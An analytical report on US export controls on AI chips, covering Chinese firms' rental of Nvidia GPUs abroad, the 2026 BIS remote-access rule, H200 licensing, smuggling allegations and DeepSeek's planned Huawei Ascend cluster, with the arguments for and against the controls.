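A cloud company outside China buys Nvidia servers and installs them in a country such as Norway or Malaysia. A Chinese company, often acting through a foreign subsidiary, leases some of the chips for a fixed period. Its engineers connect over the internet, upload their data and programs, train the model and copy it back to China. The chips never enter China or belong to a Chinese company.

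US export rules treated owning chips differently from using them through the cloud. The United States already required a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. But according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 note by the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. The agency repeated this position in 2014.

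Distance from the chips is little obstacle to training a model. The 33 trillion tokens used to pre-train V4-Pro would take up about 130 terabytes at four bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in just over a day. Sending back the finished 865-gigabyte model would take 12 minutes.

Serving Chinese users from abroad is harder because every prompt has to leave the country. Chinese law requires a government security assessment before a company sends more than a million people's personal information abroad in a year. A popular chatbot could easily exceed that limit.

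Data-centre companies expected demand in Southeast Asia to grow. In August, the research company DC Byte counted 31 planned data centres of at least 100 megawatts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Only two of that size were operating. Not all of the planned sites were for Chinese customers, and some will probably never open.

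### The best-documented rentals

The clearest evidence comes from Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips and has filed for a US stock-market listing. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, has access to these chips at Nscale's data centre in Norway. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The listing documents do not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document describes Spring only as a significant customer.

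Nscale's Chinese business has since grown. The Financial Times reported that Nscale has computing leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The deals are at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), which also gives the locations.

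| Chinese company | Nvidia chips | Place | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | More than 2,000 B200 | Norway | Leased |
| ByteDance | Number not reported | Iceland | Leased |
| Tencent | About 6,000 GB300 | Indonesia | Planned |
| Alibaba | Number not reported | Not reported | Discussed, not final |

These numbers are small compared with 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, but each Nvidia chip is much more powerful. By Tech Buzz China's estimates, Tencent's 6,000 GB300s would match 17,000 to 20,000 Ascend 950DTs in inference and 48,000 to 60,000 in training. A single lease could therefore give Tencent about a third of the training capacity of DeepSeek's planned cluster.

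Smaller developers have also looked abroad. Moonshot AI approached European data centres, mainly for inference capacity, but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Rental can be hard to distinguish from smuggling, as in the case of another provider, Megaspeed. The Singapore company supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, while Singapore has examined possible false declarations about servers shipped through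 the country to Malaysia.

According to Bot Mutiny, Megaspeed says that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business, and it has hired lawyers for an internal investigation. If the suspicions are right, some chips supposedly installed in Southeast Asia for remote use ended up in China. An exporter cannot rule this out just by checking that a data centre exists.

Nvidia had begun to limit rentals before the US rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a requirement that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers. If Nvidia measured this by revenue, Nscale would have failed the test in 2025. A few days after Downing's article, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story based on three anonymous sources, described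 companies trying to reserve overseas capacity before Washington acted.

### The new US rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not ban renting outright, and BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

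Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For each chip, TPP is its arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second, so its TPP is

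1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is about 760 H100s. For the faster B200, with a TPP of 36,000, it is about 330 chips.

| Cluster | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| 2,000 B200s leased by ByteDance in Norway | 72 million | 6 |
| 6,000 GB300s planned for Tencent in Indonesia | At least 216 million | At least 18 |
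| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, for comparison | 1.3 billion | 107 |

The limit restricts training much more than inference. A company could rent 330 B200s at each of several unconnected sites and run about 40 copies of V4-Pro at each, with one copy on every eight-chip server. But pre-training V4-Pro on 330 B200s would take about seven and a half months, even if the chips sustained a third of their rated speed. If the company linked the sites to speed up training, their chips would count towards a single limit, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance work between them.

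A data centre that first serves other customers needs a licence once it gives Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power. Data centres that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future chip supplies.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or videos on social media. The exemption could help ByteDance keep some of its overseas computing for TikTok, but it would not cover training a language model, so it would not help DeepSeek's main business.

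The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are required monthly. Nscale is British, so shipments to its planned site for Tencent in Indonesia need a licence, and the site is also subject to the limit on Chinese use. Norway and Iceland are not among the five countries, but ByteDance's leases there still count towards that limit.

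BIS called this an interim final rule, so it is already in force but could change after the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures.

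#### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to write restrictions on remote access into law. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not voted on it. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate remote access itself, whereas the November rule attaches conditions to the chips. A law would give the controls a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to drop them. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the House will have to pass a new one.

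The more modest Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a customer is misusing their services, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Senators have also proposed tracking where exported chips go and giving Congress a say over licences to sell AI chips to China.

#### First effects

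The rule affected Chinese developers within weeks. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months if it lost its overseas computing. Companies have reason to emphasise the harm, but the delays suggest that rented Nvidia chips had become important for training.

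Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to two sources. One source said the company had originally planned to spend 30 billion yuan or more on Nvidia chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, but none of the three has decided how much to move, partly because they do not know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

### Buying Nvidia chips for use in China

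US law still bars Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, including the B200 and GB300, to China. Nvidia has been allowed to sell the H200, from the earlier Hopper generation, to approved Chinese buyers since January 2026, when Washington began to consider licences case by case. The chips must travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

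A US licence alone does not get Nvidia chips into China, because Beijing also controls imports. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's US-licensed allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

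Hong Kong became the main place to keep Nvidia chips. US export law treats the city as part of China, while China treats it as a separate customs territory, so a company can have US permission to ship chips to Hong Kong but still need Chinese permission to move them to the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them all.

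Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there by November, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips Beijing is holding back have, at Nvidia's rated speeds, more than seven times the FP8 arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster and four and a half times its memory speed.

However, the estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in another quarter or not yet recorded them. The estimate could also be too high.

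Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had included none in its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume. In practice, a Chinese company that wants new H200s in December 2026 depends on supplies already in China or Hong Kong, and on Beijing's willingness to release them.

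Some buyers turn to the black market, whose size is unknown. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, another Blackwell chip, had reached $2.8 million by November. Zuhair's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* describes an earlier Bloomberg investigation of tenders and official filings for 36 data centres in western China. These documents showed that the developers wanted to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, but not that they had them.

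### DeepSeek's Nvidia supply

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The United States later restricted the H800 as well. V3's cluster had about a fortieth of the FP8 arithmetic speed planned for Ulanqab, so its size is a poor guide to how much computing power DeepSeek needs to serve many users.

It was probably also only part of what DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. These included H800s, H100s and H20s, which differ greatly in arithmetic speed, so the total is not equivalent to 50,000 H100s. DeepSeek has not published a total.

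#### The allegation about Blackwell chips

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing The Information, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. The Information's unnamed sources said the chips first went to data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. They said that after server equipment developers inspected the installations, workers took the servers apart and shipped the chips to China.

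Nvidia responded that it had seen no evidence of such fake data centres and received no tips about them. It called this kind of smuggling far-fetched but said it would follow up any tip.

Trump administration officials later claimed that DeepSeek has Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, but their claim may not be independent, because they could have relied on the same information as The Information's sources. Neither group has published serial numbers, photographs or shipping records. The investigation of Megaspeed also concerns chips sent to Southeast Asia, which makes the route more plausible, but it does not connect DeepSeek to Megaspeed.

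If DeepSeek does have the chips, their usefulness depends on how many it has. A few hundred would be useful for research, while several thousand could train a large model. There is no reliable public estimate of the number, so the allegation does not establish how much Nvidia computing power DeepSeek has. The allegation is consistent with Bloomberg's later report that DeepSeek still depends on Nvidia for training.

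#### Whether DeepSeek rents abroad

The evidence on overseas rental is weaker. In June 2025, a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls and wanted remote access to US chips in data centres there. The official declined to say whether it had succeeded. No named provider or company filing comparable to Nscale's documents has confirmed such a deal.

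DeepSeek rents computing power within China. The Energy Mag says it relied mainly on leased capacity in the past, and Liang (2026), in *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute*, took the June job advertisements as a sign that this was changing. Press reports name only Ulanqab as a location and do not say where DeepSeek would lease the further capacity mentioned in Bloomberg's July report.

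### DeepSeek's own inference chip

DeepSeek is also developing its own inference chip, though Reuters reported in July 2026 that the project was still at an early stage. The Next Web links the project to SMIC and argues that, if it succeeds, the Huawei order would be a temporary measure until DeepSeek can use its own chips.

A company that knows which models it will run can leave out chip features that only other customers need. For DeepSeek, this could mean a chip with fast memory and just enough FP8 and FP4 arithmetic for its own mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek would also avoid paying Huawei's profit margin.

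DeepSeek would still have to compete with Huawei for Chinese memory. Foreign foundries have also become harder to use. The November rule tightened checks on the chips they make for Chinese designers, and AsiaOne reports that TSMC suspended some advanced orders and steered these designers towards much older processes.

DeepSeek's chip is therefore unlikely to replace the 950DTs when the first part of the Ulanqab site opens. It would be more useful for filling the rest of the site later.

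### Renting compared with owning a Huawei cluster

Before the November rule, renting was the quicker way to get computing power. A company could start using chips as soon as a provider had installed them, while DeepSeek will probably wait until 2028 for its full order. A provider that needs to build a new site can take just as long, and now it may also have to wait for a US licence.

| | Renting Nvidia chips abroad | Owning Huawei chips at Ulanqab |
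|---|---|---|
| Start | Quick if chips are already installed and licensed | First part in late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Cost | Regular fees | About $6 billion for the cards at September prices |
| Training | Established software | Possible, but needs much more engineering |
| Chinese users' data | Leaves China | Stays in China |
| Effect of tighter US rules | Could end access | Could slow deliveries and repairs |

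Whether Ascend 950DTs or Nvidia GB300s are cheaper depends on the work. Matching one GB300 in inference would take 2.9 to 3.3 Ascend 950DTs, which would cost $108,000 to $123,000 at September's price of about $37,000 per card. Over four years of constant use, that comes to $3.10 to $3.50 an hour. Matching a GB300 in training would take eight to ten cards and cost $8.50 to $10.60 an hour.

Renting a GB300 for $5 an hour would therefore be expensive for inference but cheap for training. These thresholds leave out electricity, buildings and networks, so owning the Huawei chips would cost more than they suggest. They are also based on the assumption that DeepSeek can keep its chips busy for four years. A company with steady traffic from users would have a stronger reason to buy than one that needs a cluster for only a few months.

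If Washington refuses a licence or changes its conditions, a provider of Nvidia computing power has to cut off its Chinese customer or risk losing access to new chips. Washington cannot switch off Huawei chips that DeepSeek already owns, but tighter controls on memory or chipmaking tools could delay the rest of DeepSeek's order and make replacements scarce.

A company can get more from the two kinds of chip together than from either one alone. Suppose it has 10,000 rented GB300s and 30,000 Ascend 950DTs of its own. If it uses the Nvidia chips for training and the Huawei chips for inference, it has the equivalent of about 10,000 GB300s for each task. If it uses the Huawei chips for training and the Nvidia chips for inference, it still has about 10,000 for inference but the equivalent of only 3,000 to 3,750 for training.

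ByteDance already rents Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland while buying chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies at home. Using both kinds of chip also protects a company if one source fails, provided it has prepared its models for both, as DeepSeek has largely done with V4.

The immediate effect of the November rule on DeepSeek may be more competition for Huawei's chips. Half of Tencent's planned 30 billion yuan would pay for 60,000 Ascend 950DT cards at September prices. Tencent would not spend all of it on Huawei, because it also backs the chipmaker Enflame and needs other hardware. But AsiaOne reports that Huawei is expected to remain Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2027, when DeepSeek needs most of its order. AsiaOne's sources also warn that Chinese chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, and three of the sources expect total AI investment by China's cloud companies to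 slow.

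## What the plan shows about US export controls

DeepSeek's plan supports the case for US controls on memory and chipmaking tools more than the case for banning sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The ban has helped Huawei win customers, but Huawei cannot make enough chips for them, largely because it is short of memory chips. Beijing also keeps many Nvidia chips out of China, so US policy only partly explains why DeepSeek turned to Huawei.

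Commentators disagree about whether the controls strengthen Huawei, hold China back or make little difference to what China builds. Most made their case before Bloomberg reported the plan, so their expectations can be tested against it.

### The argument that the controls backfire

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first, that is a horrible outcome," he said. He was worried that developers would optimise leading models for Huawei's chips, leaving Nvidia's at a disadvantage. At the time, DeepSeek was preparing V4 for Huawei's Ascend 950PR, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’*. In its September article on the plan, The Next Web applied "horrible outcome" more broadly,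 to DeepSeek running on Huawei chips at all.

Huang says half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they cannot buy Nvidia chips, they will write their software for Huawei's. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so users in the Middle East or Africa who download them would have a reason to buy Huawei chips, and Nvidia would lose sales outside China too. ITIF (2025), a US technology policy think tank, adds that American chipmakers need worldwide revenue to pay for their next generation of products. Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion charge from restrictions on the H20.

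Patel objected that an open model can run on any accelerator and that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Tesla and Apple sold large numbers of cars and phones in China without locking in their customers. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands because moving software takes a lot of work.

V4 partly supports both views. Moving the model to Ascend took a lot of engineering, but it ran on both Nvidia and Huawei chips on launch day, so DeepSeek did not come out "on Huawei first".

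The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called Huang an unreliable narrator who was promoting Nvidia's interests. Huang's commercial interest does not make his argument wrong, but some of his factual claims look doubtful. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, while Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 in 2025.

Huawei agrees with Huang that developers are becoming less dependent on CUDA. Liao, the HiSilicon scientist, told journalists in September that software had been the main obstacle for Ascend two years earlier, according to 芯智讯. Since then, leading laboratories have begun to write large fused kernels in newer programming languages, whose compilers can target different chips. DeepSeek's use of TileLang fits this description.

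However, Liao attributed the change mainly to the growing complexity of models, which would have happened even without export controls. The change also weakens the case for selling Nvidia chips to China. If developers can move between chips more easily, access to Nvidia's hardware will do less to keep them using it.

The controls probably speed up work on Huawei's software. Epoch AI describes how developers who are short of chips could find faults in Huawei's products and help fix them, which would attract more developers, as happened with Nvidia. It thinks this process is still at an early stage. The best sign of it is The Information's report that DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips.

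#### Huawei's claim to have overtaken Nvidia

On 17 September 2026, Huawei's Xu told journalists that Ascend "should" have overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, based on the data Huawei could collect, according to *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026), an account by the Chinese business outlet 界面新闻. Xu was more cautious than the headlines, and said that Nvidia's share was hard to count. Xu gave no figures and did not say whether the comparison was in chips, money or computing power.

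The claim is plausible for new, legal sales in mainland China. The 950PRs and 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would be worth about $12.5 billion even at early-2026 prices. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October, and deliveries before August were negligible. Huawei's data probably leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Huawei lead would also be weak evidence that customers prefer its chips, because Nvidia can barely enter the market.

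### The argument that the controls work

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, is one of the main defenders of the controls. When the Trump administration approved H200 sales in December 2025, he argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia and that Washington should keep its restrictions. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he also rejected Huang's statement that China was only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

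Supporters do not expect the controls to stop China completely. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, the aim was to prolong the US lead during a critical period. By that standard, a large Huawei cluster in 2028 would not mean the controls had failed if they had delayed it, made it smaller and raised its cost.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is less confident. It partly blames DeepSeek's success on poor enforcement of earlier controls. It says the United States must prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, but that controls can at best slow both. As an example of the enforcement problem, Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another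 company in 2024.

#### The gap in computing capacity

Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 will have the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is several times as powerful.

| Source | Comparison | Chinese capacity as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All Huawei chips against Nvidia's, 2026 | Less than 4% |
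| Epoch AI | Only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, 2026 | About 0.5% |
| Epoch AI | The same, measured by memory speed, 2026 | 1.4% |
| Epoch AI | Only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, 2028 | About 1% |
| Epoch AI | The same, measured by memory speed, 2028 | 3.2% |
| Estimates cited by Patel | Chinese computing capacity against US capacity | About 10% |
| Huang | Any other country against the United States | About 1% |

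The rows for Chinese HBM leave out the 950PR, although its memory is probably Chinese too. Including those 750,000 chips would raise the 2026 share from 0.5% to about 2%.

Huang's figure was a remark in conversation, but it fits poorly with the claim in the same interview that China already has plenty of computing power.

Epoch AI's figures compare the annual output of two companies, not two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, while China has other chipmakers and uses Nvidia chips it has bought, rented or smuggled. The gap between the countries may therefore be closer to Patel's tenfold, though US companies also have many chips designed by Google and Amazon.

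By any of these estimates, DeepSeek's plan would do little to close the gap. At its estimated 2026 rate, Nvidia takes about 31 hours to produce chips with as much total computing power as 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, and a little over three days to match their total memory bandwidth.

#### Waiting, price and training

The September report supports the claim that the controls slow DeepSeek down, because the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek would also pay heavily for the chips. At the 950DT's September price of more than $37,000, Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, offers nearly twice as much memory speed and more than six times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar. DeepSeek cannot legally buy the B300 for use in China, so the difference is a rough measure of what the ban costs it. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT, the two chips would offer the same memory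 speed per dollar.

Training also still depends on Nvidia. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners at an AI conference in Shanghai in July put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Graylin concluded that Chinese developers still largely trained their most advanced models on rented Blackwell-class hardware abroad. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) reported in June that Chinese chips were succeeding in inference but struggling with training.

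DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang, told investors that the main difference between China and the United States in AI is computing power, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The Taiwanese site TechNews reports that Liang said DeepSeek's resources support only models on the order of 10 billion parameters. Liang presumably meant the parameters used for each token, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion in total. An executive raising money has a reason to stress a shortage of computing power, but Liang's account agrees with what others in the industry have said.

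How long the controls have delayed China is less clear. Graylin mentions congressional projections that China will be able to make the equivalent of an H200 in 2028. On paper, Huawei's 960DT would match the H200's FP8 speed and have twice its memory speed. Huawei has moved the chip's planned launch from the fourth quarter of 2027, the date in its 2025 roadmap, to the first quarter of that year. But complete machines are due only in the second half, and large-scale supply could take until 2028 or later.

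Xu expects many developers to train on 950DT SuperPoDs from 2027 and says early tests went well. This is a seller's forecast, but if it proves right, supporters of the controls will lose one of their best pieces of evidence.

The supporters also cannot dismiss the Ulanqab cluster just because it is for inference. Patel argued on security grounds that computing power determines how many copies of a dangerous model a country can run. A million automated hackers would be a greater threat than a thousand, even if the same chips could not have trained the model. DeepSeek is not reported to be planning anything like this, but the argument applies to any large inference cluster.

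### The argument that China would have built it anyway

SemiAnalysis argues that Beijing wants control over every layer of AI, from chips to finished services. It compares the policy to China's treatment of Google in the 2010s, when the government pushed the company out and domestic firms grew in its place. Xu calls self-sufficiency in chips the only way forward for China. On this view, a Chinese developer would have faced pressure to build a large cluster of domestic chips whatever Washington did.

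The timing partly supports this. ITIF notes that TSMC was already making Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019. China began its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme in early 2022, months before the US imposed its first broad controls on AI chips that October.

Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200 suggests that US policy is not the only thing protecting Huawei's market. Washington now permits sales of the H200, which outperforms the 950DT, but Beijing has reportedly left hundreds of thousands of the chips in Hong Kong.

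Liang's reported remarks also suggest that DeepSeek has political reasons for buying from Huawei. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, leaked minutes of the investor meeting record Liang saying that larger companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips. He reportedly said DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

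Liang was talking about 16,000 chips, which would have cost $400 million to $500 million at July prices. The planned 160,000 would cost about $6 billion. A company is unlikely to spend that much mainly out of goodwill, so DeepSeek probably also needs the computing power and cannot get enough of it elsewhere.

Beijing's policy is hard to separate from Washington's. Xu argued for self-sufficiency because China cannot depend on suppliers who may sell it a chip one day and refuse the next. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's all-out effort to develop its own chips as a response to the controls. Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, but the restrictions gave companies like DeepSeek a commercial reason to help build it.

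Cheap power is a better explanation for DeepSeek's choice of site than for its choice of chips. Huang told Patel that a country with abundant energy can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this assumes that the extra chips are available. At 2.1 kilowatts per 950DT, including cooling, a year's electricity costs about 6,400 yuan in Ulanqab and 11,000 yuan at the 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour typical of eastern China. Over four years, DeepSeek would save about 18,000 yuan per chip, or 7% of the card's September price. The 160,000 chips would also use less than half of the site's gigawatt of power, so chips are scarcer than power.

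Without export controls, DeepSeek could plausibly still have planned a very large data centre in Ulanqab, but it probably would not have filled so much of it with Huawei chips. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

### The predictions compared

The table sets out what each argument implies, though its supporters do not always spell this out.

| | Controls backfire | Controls work | China would have built it anyway | Evidence so far |
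|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Huawei grows fast enough to replace Nvidia | Huawei grows but stays far behind | Output follows Chinese policy | Output nearly doubles in 2026 but stays below 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
| Price | Falls as Huawei expands | Stays high | Buyers accept a premium for Chinese chips | Rose sharply in summer 2026 |
| Training | Moves to Huawei | Stays on Nvidia | Moves to Chinese chips under official pressure | DeepSeek reportedly stays on Nvidia; Meituan has used Chinese chips |
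| Model quality | Chinese models keep up and run best on Huawei | Chinese models fall behind | Depends more on researchers than on chips | Chinese models are competitive, but many were trained on Nvidia chips |

Chip volume and price support the view that the controls work, at least for now. But producers in a protected market can charge high prices at first and then use the profits to expand, so high prices in 2026 do not refute the argument that the controls backfire. Falling prices and much higher output late in the decade would support that argument.

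Model quality is the weakest test of the export controls. Heritage acknowledges that DeepSeek's models compete with American ones, but points out that DeepSeek trained them largely on US chips. Their success shows that the controls did not stop DeepSeek from training good models, but it does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia. Chinese developers reported delays after the November rule on rentals, which suggests that access to Nvidia chips still matters.

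### Chips, memory, tools and remote access

This case supports the ban on finished chips less than it supports the other export controls. The ban makes DeepSeek wait and pay more, but it also sends customers to Huawei. Liang's remark about "noncompliant" chips suggests that some banned chips still get through, though he did not say which chips or how many.

US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how much Huawei can gain from customers that the chip controls push toward it. The argument that export controls backfire depends on Huawei being able to turn higher sales into higher production, but while HBM is scarce, more orders mostly raise prices. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers.

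The memory controls would have had an effect sooner if Chinese companies had not had time to stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that chips with foreign HBM still account for about 43% of Huawei's 2026 output, measured by computing power. Smuggling could weaken the controls' effect further but would not eliminate it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

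Over time, the memory controls could have the same side effect as the chip ban because they give CXMT a protected market for HBM. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12–18% of the computing power that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2028.

The controls on chipmaking tools should become more important as memory becomes less scarce. They keep SMIC from packing transistors more densely, so Huawei's chips have less computing power per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to grow from 2.7 times in 2026 to nine times in 2028. Chinese contacts told Graylin that a usable domestic version of the most advanced lithography machines was about five years away.

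The tool controls have a gap, however. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its Ascend chips from 2030, and most of the machines for joining the layers are not subject to US controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Stacking will come too late for the first chips at Ulanqab.

Rentals weakened the chip ban, but they also reduced Chinese developers' need to train on Huawei's chips. The November rule strengthens the ban but increases that need. While Huawei is short of memory, the extra demand for its chips will mostly raise prices and lengthen waits. If the rule is still in force when Chinese memory becomes plentiful, that demand could help Huawei expand.
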